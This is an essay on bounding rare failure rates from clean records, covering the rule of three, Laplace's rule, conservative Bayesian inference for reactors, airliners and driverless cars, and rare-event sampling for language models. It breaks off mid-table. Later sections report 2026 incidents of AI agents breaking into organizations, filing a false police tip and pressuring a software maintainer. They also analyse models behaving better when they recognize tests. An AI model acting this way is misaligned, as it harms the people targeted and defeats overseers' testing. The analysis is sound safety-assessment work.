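Whether the prior adds one imaginary event or half of one hardly matters after ten real events, but after none, the prior supplies the whole numerator of the estimated probability. Winkler and colleagues show that other symmetrical priors can change the result more. As a falls toward zero in Beta(a, a), the contrast agent's 95% limit also falls toward zero, even though the data are the same 167 patients. Such a prior puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and the clean record removes the weight near 1, leaving most of the rest near 0.

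These priors are all symmetrical around one half, so each implies a 50% chance that a contrast agent injures more than half the patients who receive it, which no one believes.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula that forecasters still use, also assumes a uniform prior. After S events in n trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(n + 2) that the event will occur on the next trial, or 1/(n + 2) if there have been none.

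Laplace's rule requires a count of trials, but a period of time can be divided into trials in many ways. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years and ask for the chance that it will have none in the next ten. If the decade is one trial, the chance is 2/3. If each year is a trial, it is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, or 11/21. With N trials per decade, it is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is just over 1/2 if each day is a trial. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is therefore 33% with one ten-year trial, 48% with yearly trials and almost 50% with daily trials, although the evidence is the same.

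The differences come from the priors. Before any observations, a uniform prior on the probability of an earthquake per decade gives even odds of one in a given decade. A uniform prior on the probability per year gives odds of 10 to 1, and one on the probability per day gives odds of about 3,650 to 1. Someone who switches from years to days probably won't notice that they have assumed an earthquake is nearly certain each decade in a region they know nothing about.

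Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that depends only on the ratio of the two periods. After a time T without the event, the probability of a further time t without it is

T/(T + t).

A prior that does not depend on the unit of time has a density proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the event rate. With no observed events, that prior leads to the absurd result that the event will certainly never happen. Adding one imaginary event to the record avoids this. The resulting formula can also be derived by letting the number of trials in Laplace's rule go to infinity, or from a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favors simple hypotheses.

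The imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, it gives a dam that has stood for one year a 50% chance of failing in the second.

The formula also implies that everything that has not happened yet will happen eventually, since T/(T + t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Avoiding that implication requires some prior probability on a rate of exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* recounts how Haldane, a biologist, proposed a variant of Laplace's rule that allows for a law without exceptions. But this approach can make an event seem impossible on too little evidence. If half the prior is on zero and the other half is uniform, ten clean trials raise the probability that the event is impossible from 1/2 to 11/12.

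### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had arrived at T/(T + t) three decades earlier, while asking what a failure-free test shows about a program. They used the Gamma distributions, which do for a rate per hour what the Beta distributions do for a probability per trial. Gamma(a, b) is roughly equivalent to having seen a failures in b hours, and t clean hours turn it into Gamma(a, b + t). To represent ignorance, they treated all failure rates as equally likely. (Strictly speaking, this is not a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite, but the posterior is a proper one.)

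Under this prior, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another t hours. We would therefore have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing before we could give it even odds of lasting another billion. The odds are better only over shorter periods. For example, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours.

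Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is unrealistic, so they also asked what an observer with real opinions would have to believe before the test to trust the program after it. In their example, the program needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. They looked for Gamma priors that give the program even odds of surviving another million hours once it has passed. Before the test, an observer with one such prior already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and an observer with another gave it 49.9%. They concluded that anyone who believes in the million hours after such a test must essentially have believed in them already.

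The probability that a program lasts a million hours, given that it has passed the test, is the original probability divided by the probability of passing. The first observer gave the program a 92% chance of passing, so the pass could raise the probability of any claim by a factor of at most 1.09.

Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion is slightly too strong, because it leaves out observers who thought the program might well fail early. Suppose someone gave it a 50% chance of failing within 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of lasting a million. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they would also give it a 50% chance of lasting a million, and there is a Gamma prior that fits these beliefs. But developers rarely submit safety-critical software to a final test that they think it has a 50% chance of failing. If they are nearly sure it will pass, they learn very little when it does.

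### The case for informative priors

Winkler and colleagues recommend building existing knowledge into the prior whenever no events have been observed. For the new contrast agent, they suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both numbers. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the 1.8% given by the rule of three. If the prior mean stays at 0.15% and the prior's weight varies from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, the limit changes considerably but never exceeds 0.4%.

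The general argument for using prior evidence is persuasive, because nobody who knows the old agent should give even odds that the new one injures most patients. The particular prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), is harder to accept. It also implies a probability of about 66% that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, and of nearly 50% that it is below one in a billion. A radiologist who supplied the mean and the 95% point would probably reject both claims. They result only from fitting a Beta curve to those two figures, yet they are much of the reason the limit is so low.

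Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who has to state any complete prior distribution ends up adding assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions may do no harm when the data include plenty of failures, but they strongly affect the conclusion when there are few or none.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

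In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only the part of a prior they can defend, then derive the worst conclusion compatible with it. The method grew out of arguments about nuclear safety. When British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B power station in the early 1990s, the target for its protection software was no more than 1 failure in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stricter figure could safely treat the looser one as true.

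Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), worked out how confident someone must be in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to conclude that the overall chance of failure is no more than 1 in 1,000. They must be 99.91% sure if, in the worst case, the system fails every time when the 1 in 10,000 claim is wrong. Under that assumption, 0.1% of doubt would by itself contribute a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example in workshop slides. If someone is 90% confident that the failure probability is 1 in 10 million, and it is 1 in 100 if they are wrong, the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000.

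A clean record lowers the worst-case chance of failure quickly at first. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next occasion is 1.05%. A single success lowers it to about 0.3%, because it rules out a system that always fails. After 50 occasions without a failure, it is 0.057%.

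The figure never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the record grows. The expert has not said how the 99% is distributed below that point, so the worst case puts all of it at 1 in 2,000. A stronger conclusion requires some prior probability that the program has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to defend than a claim about a tiny but non-zero failure rate, at least for a simple, formally verified program.

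The method takes its simplest form when the question is whether a failure rate is below a target p. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the rate is negligible compared with p, and have nothing to say about the other 10%. The worst case puts that 10% just above p. A much higher rate would probably have produced an event by now, so a clean record would count heavily against it. A rate just above p misses the target and still has the best chance of surviving the record. After n clean trials, the two possibilities have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 × e^(−pn), so the confidence that the system meets the target is

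0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−pn)).

With 90% prior confidence, the posterior confidence reaches 95% when e^(−pn) = 9/19, so n = ln(19/9)/p, or about 0.75/p. The rule of three would require 3/p, four times as much. With 50% prior confidence, n must be about 2.9/p, close to the rule of three. With 10%, it must be about 5.1/p.

### Results for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They assumed that a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Assessors might be confident that it has succeeded if, for example, each car has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. If assessors start out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough.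 If they start out 10% confident, the cars must travel 476 million. RAND, which used no prior, calculated 275 million.

A uniform prior also gives 275 million miles, fewer than the 476 million under the conservative prior, even though it starts with a probability of only about 1 in 92 million that the cars are as safe as human drivers, far below 10%. Under a uniform prior on the probability of death per mile, almost all unsafe cars are so dangerous that they would kill someone within a few miles, so a short clean drive rules them out. The conservative prior instead puts the unsafe cars only slightly above the human death rate. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that uniform and Jeffreys priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent, and this is one way that can happen.

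High prior confidence can increase the mileage required after a death. For a stricter target of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the conservative formula with 90% prior confidence requires about 190 million miles without a death, while a uniform prior requires about 730 million. Zhao and colleagues calculated that after one death, the conservative requirement is 3.88 billion miles, but the uniform prior requires only 1.15 billion. The conservative requirement rises so much because the death changes the worst case. The assessors had said only that the cars were probably at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is compatible with the cars being almost perfect. A death is extremely surprising for an almost perfect car, so it counts strongly against the assessors' 90% confidence.

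A prior that is cautious for one quantity also isn't necessarily cautious for another. The prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next occasion differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence that a target has been met. Zhao and colleagues warn that using either prior in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), if assessors doubt this, the confidence they can conservatively claim can rise with the number of clean tests, reach a maximum and then fall toward zero. Confidence can fall because a very long run without failures would also be expected if the tests all resembled one another.

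### Releasing a system in stages

A clean record can also grow after release, if the release is gradual. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably approve new airliners. The goal is to have no catastrophic failures over the lifetime of all aircraft of a type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by 2014. Flight tests before approval might provide only 1,000.

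When a new aircraft type enters service, however, regulators need confidence only about the first six months, while few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

The calculation starts with the assessors' confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. If it has none, it never fails. If it has some, it fails with an unknown probability q per flight. For each planned stage, one can find the q that makes a failure in that stage most likely, given that none has occurred so far. The result depends on how large the stage is compared with all earlier exposure:

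| Size of the next stage | Worst-case chance of failure, 90% confidence | Worst-case chance of failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of past exposure | 0.37% | 0.035% |
| Equal to past exposure | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Ten times past exposure | 7.3% | 0.72% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 1% |

A fleet that starts with 1,000 test flights and doubles its total every six months passes 62 million flights in eight years. If each six-month stage adds only a tenth to the total, it takes 58 years. The worst-case chance of a failure in each stage does not fall as the record grows, because the stages grow in proportion to it. But the chances for successive stages cannot add up to more than the 10% or 1% in the last row, since software without faults never fails.

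*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns the idea into a method for managing the release of a new type of system. The method keeps the risk of accidents acceptable at each stage and uses safe operation in that stage to justify the next. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), it gives a lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over a fixed future period, so nobody has to make claims about the system's whole lifetime at once.

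The first stage has no operating record, so confidence in the system rests on the prior assessment alone. Suppose that assessment gives 90% confidence that the system has no fault. In the worst case, a faulty system fails at once, so the first trial carries a 10% risk however small the stage is. Test flights reduce the risk to later passengers, but the first test crew has only the assessment to rely on. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) stresses that such an assessment may be wrong, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

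In his workshop slides, Strigini suggests a partial remedy he calls "backup claims". Safety analyses often contain facts that would still support a weaker claim if the main one were false. If assessors can show that even faulty software would fail no more than once in 10,000 flights, the risk on the first flight falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Staging makes it more likely that a fault will show up while few aircraft are flying, though it doesn't make faulty software safer. It also depends on people being able to stop after a failure.

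### How much of the work the prior does

An obvious objection to the 69 million miles is that most of the final confidence comes from the prior, and arithmetically it does. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1, whereas RAND's 275 million miles would multiply them by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, the prior supplies three-quarters of the final confidence.

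How much this matters depends on the length of the record. The same formula gives the confidence that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers for assessors with different starting points:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | After 69 million clean miles | After 275 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
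| 50% | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 68% | over 99.9% |

After 69 million miles, assessors who disagreed at the start still disagree widely, so the objection holds in the case where the method saves the most driving. After a billion miles, their initial views no longer matter. Their views converge only if the miles come from the same cars in the same conditions. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the earlier record comes from a different setting, and confidence levels off at about 90% however long that record becomes.

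A manager who approves a car after a clean record of any length has some view about what the car was like beforehand, so leaving out the prior would not settle the disagreement. Stating a prior of 90% at least gives critics a number to question, and they can reasonably ask where it came from. Zhao and colleagues would estimate it from the share of similar systems that, after similar checks, proved free of dangerous faults in long use. They would then reduce that share somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

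There are rarely enough past cases. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to this problem in 1993. If a way of building software has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the expected probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This probability reaches 90% after eight successes and 99% after 98. A project counts as a success only if its system is known to have met its target failure rate, and when that rate is very low, establishing this takes an enormous amount of failure-free use.

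Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that the industry had missed its chance to collect such evidence. Verification tools had improved and engineers had more experience with them, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false.

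## When past exposure counts as evidence about the future

Every bound so far treats past trials as a fair sample of future ones. Statisticians call trials exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that past ones can stand in for future ones. In practice this comes down to four conditions. Trials must not tend to fail together, somebody must notice every event, future use must resemble past use, and the system must stay the same. When one of these fails, the bound gets weaker, and a short formula gives the new value:

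| Condition | How it fails | 95% upper bound after n clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Trials come in clusters of m, with correlation r inside a cluster | 3(1 + (m − 1)r)/n |
| Complete detection | People notice only a share d of events | 3/(nd) |
| Representative use | A share w of future use is of a kind never tried | about w + 3/n |
| Unchanged system | Only k of the n trials used the current version | 3/k |

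Developers usually know k. The clean record gives no value for r, d or w, so somebody has to find them another way or guess.

### Trials that fail together

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 prompts, made up of 100 questions each worded 100 ways. If the chatbot answers one wording safely, it will probably answer the others safely too, so the extra wordings add less evidence than the same number of new questions would.

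Let r be the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. For a rare event, r is roughly the chance that one trial fails given that another in its cluster has failed. A failure in a cluster of m trials therefore comes with (m − 1)r others on average, which makes a batch of 1 + (m − 1)r. If failures arrive in batches of that size, there are fewer separate occasions on which one could have shown up, and n shrinks to

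n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

For the 10,000 prompts, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the bound. The formula gives the worst case for a clean record, because it assumes all batches are equally large. If some are small, there are more batches, and a clean record is harder to get by luck. But a developer who has seen no failures can't measure how failures cluster, and so has to estimate r from knowledge of the system.

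There is often good reason to expect failures to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. A first failure can also corrupt a program's memory and make the next one more likely.

Their model links each trial to the one before it. The system fails with probability p on any given trial, and after a failure it fails again with probability λ. The chance of n clean trials is then

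(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

If λ = p, trials are independent and the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. If λ is much larger than p, n trials count as only about n(1 − λ) independent ones, so a system with λ = 0.9 needs about ten times as many trials for the same evidence. At λ = 1, the system either fails every trial or passes every trial, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − p regardless of its length. A system with a failure probability just above a target of 1 in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 99.99%.

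Because nobody knows λ, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, software that was meant to fail no more than once in 100,000 trials has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor had given just a 0.35% chance to positive correlation, the 99% limit is 1 in 10. (The paper calls this a difference of four orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 2,100.)

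The limit moves so far because the record is less likely under the good explanation than under the bad one. Software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. Software that has a 10% chance of failing every test, and otherwise passes every test, has a 90% chance of passing them all. With more tests, the first probability falls toward zero while the second stays at 90%, so conservative confidence eventually falls.

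Doubts about negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, have no such effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* finds that varying these doubts makes no visible difference to the result, because a system with negative correlation would already have failed.

The possibility that the software has no faults keeps confidence from collapsing, since faultless software also passes every test, but confidence still has an upper limit. If an assessor is initially 70% confident that the software is faultless and gives a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, conservative confidence that it meets a target of 1 in 10,000 never exceeds about 93%. If the assessor raises the chance of correlation to the entire remaining 30%, confidence stays at 70% however many tests the software passes.

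Seeing software fail can, surprisingly, help build confidence in it. Software that has both passed and failed doesn't always do the same thing, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty, though only after a great many further successes.

Perfect correlation has several ordinary causes in real testing. The program that generates the tests may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the program that checks the answers may miss the errors. In either case the system passes every test regardless of its true failure rate, so another 100,000 tests of the same sort add no evidence about that rate. Checking the two programs would be more useful.

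### Events that nobody noticed

If people notice only a share d of events, a trial produces a noticed event with probability pd. A record with no noticed events limits pd to 3/n, so the bound on p is

3/(nd).

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) is stricter, allowing statistical claims only if every failure is detected. That includes failures hidden by other failures, as when one component breaks down and nobody notices that a second has stopped working. The formula allows for imperfect detection, but only if d is known.

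Testers can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches all 30 planted failures, the rule of three limits the share it misses to 10%, so d is at least 90%. This bound holds only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones.

Events can also come to light late. This happened in 2026 with several incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations that dated back to April. A count of such break-ins based on public reports in mid-July would have missed all three.

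Longer reporting delays followed. On September 28 the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on May 28 and June 9. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents they were, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On July 18 an Anthropic model used a website to submit a false tip for the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9.

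The count for a known incident can also grow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between July 8 and July 13. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed four more affected services by July 30. A wider review of its models' activity then led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations by September 26, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

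A delay before events surface lowers d for recent exposure. If people use a system at a constant rate for six months and events take three months to surface, only the first three months of use count, so the bound doubles. If use has instead been doubling every month for a long time, the last three months contain seven-eighths of all use, and the bound is eight times as high. For the same total use, a faster-growing system therefore has a less informative record.

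The share d also varies with the type of event. People would notice a catastrophe that killed thousands in less than four months, so d is close to 1 for such an event. It is lower for failures that are harder to notice, including ones that might serve as a warning. The delays alone don't show how many of these failures are still undiscovered, or whether there are any.

Even when people notice a failure, they may not record what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) examines how this missing information hinders a safety assessment, using the example of a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and wants to reach 95% confidence that it meets a looser one.

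Until a failure occurs, the monitor needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the analysis accounts for the kind of failure. If one failure follows about 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor who knows its kind needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, while an analysis that ignores the kind requires roughly a thousandth as many. Under a weaker assumption about the monitor, no number of clean decisions is enough.

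Under the weaker assumption, the assessor may have believed that a good monitor never makes one of the two errors. If that error occurs, the assessor must conclude that the monitor isn't good, and a longer record can't change that conclusion. An assessor who leaves out which error occurred to be cautious therefore gets a more optimistic answer.

### Uses that nobody has tried

The record limits the failure rate only for uses that occurred in it. Suppose a share w of future use is of a kind that nobody has tried. For familiar uses the bound is 3/n, but unfamiliar ones might fail every time. The overall bound is

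(1 − w) × 3/n + w,

which never falls below w.

After 3 million clean trials, the bound for familiar use is 1 in a million. If 0.1% of future use is new, the overall bound is 0.0001% + 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000. Another 300 million familiar trials would barely change it. If engineers can show by analysis that the new uses fail no more than once in 100 trials, the bound falls to about 1 in 90,000, but it then depends on their analysis as well as on the number of clean trials.

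Some uses are not new but merely scarce in the record. If a kind of use makes up a share v of past trials, the record contains vn of them, and the bound for that kind is 3/(vn). If the same kind makes up a share w of future use, it could contribute failures at a rate of

(3/n) × (w/v).

The kind of exposure with the largest ratio w/v, its share of future exposure divided by its share of past exposure, sets the overall bound. If that kind is driving in rain at night, which made up 1% of a driverless car's test miles and will make up 20% of its future miles, the bound is 20 times the usual 3/n.

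Companies often skip this comparison when they call software "proven in use", meaning that it has run long enough to qualify for a new job. Ladkin and Littlewood report that, according to assessors, many developers just want to put in the numbers. In their example, a client wants to use an existing operating system for a safety function. The system has run for 100 million hours without a failure of that function. The standard IEC 61508 requires 30 million failure-free hours to claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per hour.

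Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the future inputs would have to follow exactly the same distribution as the past ones. For an operating system, a single input in the mathematical sense is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice, and they say it is a mystery to them how anyone could show that the past and future distributions match.

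They argue for "identical" instead of "similar" with the example of software that has a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of the operating record because they seem irrelevant, and the new owner may not know that the mode exists. If the new setting produces that combination once every 10,000 hours, the software fails at least that often. This rate is more than 3,000 times the upper bound of 3 failures per 100 million hours, which was calculated from 100 million hours without a failure.

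A second case shows how hard it is to list the relevant conditions. A developer had taken steps to keep a program from depending on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody would have thought to record GPS reception as one of the conditions in its operating history. Daniels and Tudor also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software.

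If past and future inputs had to be identical, almost no record would count as evidence, including those of airliners and human drivers. A more workable requirement is that the differences between inputs do not affect whether the system fails. This is easiest to argue for systems that return to the same starting state after each short task, and Ladkin and Littlewood accept the argument for some nuclear protection systems. It is much harder to argue for a general-purpose system whose users keep finding new uses for it.

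*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026) proposes a way to use an old record in part instead of accepting or discarding all of it. In its example, a driverless car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations in each season.

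The target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, the assessor can conservatively be 84.4% confident that the car meets this target. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones.

So even a small change of setting, with the same car on the same streets, reduces the weight of the evidence by about seven-eighths. That fraction also depends on the 90%, which is a judgment. A lower share of bad weather supports it, but summer may bring hazards that a comparison of weather would miss, such as more cyclists.

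### A system that keeps changing

A program's behavior can change even if nobody edits it. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its own runs, using a counter that holds numbers up to 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter goes back to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Based on the 65,535 correct runs, the rule of three put the probability of failure below 1 in 21,000, but the next run was certain to fail. The trials were not exchangeable because their order mattered.

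A restarted program does not always start afresh. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the core of the Linux operating system deliberately does not clear part of its memory at start-up, and uses the contents to generate random numbers. According to a story they repeat, a programmer cleared that memory to tidy up, and some important functions stopped working.

When developers edit a program, the count of clean trials starts again. An edit that removes one fault can introduce another, and trials of the old code place no limit on how often the new code fails. If a company releases a new version every month and use is constant, then after a year the current version has a twelfth of the total exposure, and the upper bound on its failure rate is twelve times the bound calculated from the total. Daniels and Tudor allow earlier data to count only if someone can justify why the change does not invalidate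 the data.

Exposure from before an edit can still count if the edit cannot affect the relevant function, for example because that function runs on separate hardware. The developer's record with earlier edits can also justify counting it. If each update is a trial, and none of 30 updates introduced a serious fault, the upper bound on the chance that the next one does is about 10%. That is a weak limit, and each past update needs long use before anyone can call it free of serious faults. It is harder still to justify treating earlier AI models as trials for a later, more capable one.

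Restarting the count after a failure can be too lenient, even though it sounds cautious. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examine a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The test must show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software fails, the developers repair it, and the regulator has to decide what test the repaired version must pass.

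Requiring the same 4,602 again ignores all the earlier successes, which is why it looks strict. It also ignores the failure. An early failure is bad news about how well the developers work or how difficult the problem is, and the repaired version comes from the same people. Littlewood and Wright therefore keep the whole record and count the failure against the new version. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,635:

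| First failure on emergency number | Further clean emergencies required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

By this standard, a simple restart is too lenient if the failure comes before number 2,033 and too strict if it comes later. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that the rule assumes the repair adds no new fault. If that is in doubt, a regulator could require whichever test is longer.

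When several conditions each reduce the effective number of trials, the reductions multiply. Suppose a system has 3 million clean trials, but only a quarter of them used the current version, clustering halves the effective number, and people notice only half of all events. The record is then equivalent to 187,500 trials, and the bound is 1 in 62,500 instead of 1 in a million. If 0.1% of future use is also new, the bound is again about 1 in 1,000, and improving the other three conditions would barely change it.

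### Attackers who adapt and models that recognize tests

Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for inputs that make a system fail. Ladkin and Littlewood note that someone who knew how to trigger the hidden maintenance mode could keep the software out of action almost continuously. The most common input would then be one that never appeared in the operating record.

A chatbot's clean record reflects the prompts its past users sent, and its failure rate can rise when the prompts change. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10 million prompts and has answered 3 million without giving one. Attackers who send a million varied prompts a day should find a dangerous answer in about ten days, even if they guess at random. Once they publish the prompt, anyone can copy it. If 0.1% of later prompts are copies and the developer has not blocked them, the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000,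 which is 10,000 times the original rate.

Past attacks provide some exposure of the right kind. There is more evidence that a system is secure if it has withstood a year of serious attempts than if nobody has attacked it. But 3/n holds only if next year's attempts are a random sample from the same source as last year's, and they will not be, because attackers learn from each other and change their methods after every fix.

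The system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Daniels and Tudor mention malicious code that runs only under conditions its author chose, so that a program works normally for years and passes every test. An AI model could produce a similar record if it behaved better whenever it recognized a test, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Let s be the share of tests that the model recognizes, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. Only the other n(1 − s) tests can reveal anything, so the bound on its failure rate when it does not think it is in a test is

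3/(n(1 − s)).

With 3 million clean tests, the bound is 1 in a million if the model recognizes none of them as tests, 1 in 100,000 if it recognizes 90%, and 1 in 1,000 if it recognizes 99.9%. If it recognizes them all, the tests provide no bound, however many it passes.

Measuring s is difficult. Developers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can react to the signs of a test without writing about them. More realistic tests should lower s, but they would not help with the tests a model still recognizes.

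Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, especially if they ask it to attack something. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model then pressured a real software maintainer, the Associated Press reported after Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 23. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

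In that case, the model continued after learning that the situation was real. But few users ask a model to break into a network, so the incident is weak evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use. A record from ordinary use would be better evidence, and it would also reduce the problem of recognition, since most of the prompts would not come from testers. Its value would depend mainly on d, because outside a test, often nobody checks what the model did.

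## Estimating rare AI outputs without waiting for them

Under the rule of three, it takes 3 million prompts without a certain dangerous answer to show that a chatbot gives that answer less than once in a million prompts. Rare-event sampling can estimate such a probability from a few hundred or a few thousand outputs by deliberately producing the rare answer and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

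Language models suit this approach because developers can run them as often as they like and see the probability of each answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes the probability of every token it could choose. Developers can multiply the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the exact probability of the whole answer, a calculation nobody can do for an allergic reaction or a Shuttle flight.

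Two papers brought these methods to language models. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model output a particular token next. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), Jones and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number a released model receives. Most later work estimates the probability of whole answers.

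### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, one draws answers from an altered model that gives the rare output more often. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the altered model).

Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the total number of answers gives an estimate of their probability under the original model.

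Suppose a chatbot can answer a certain prompt harmfully in only two ways, A and B:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 |
| B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |

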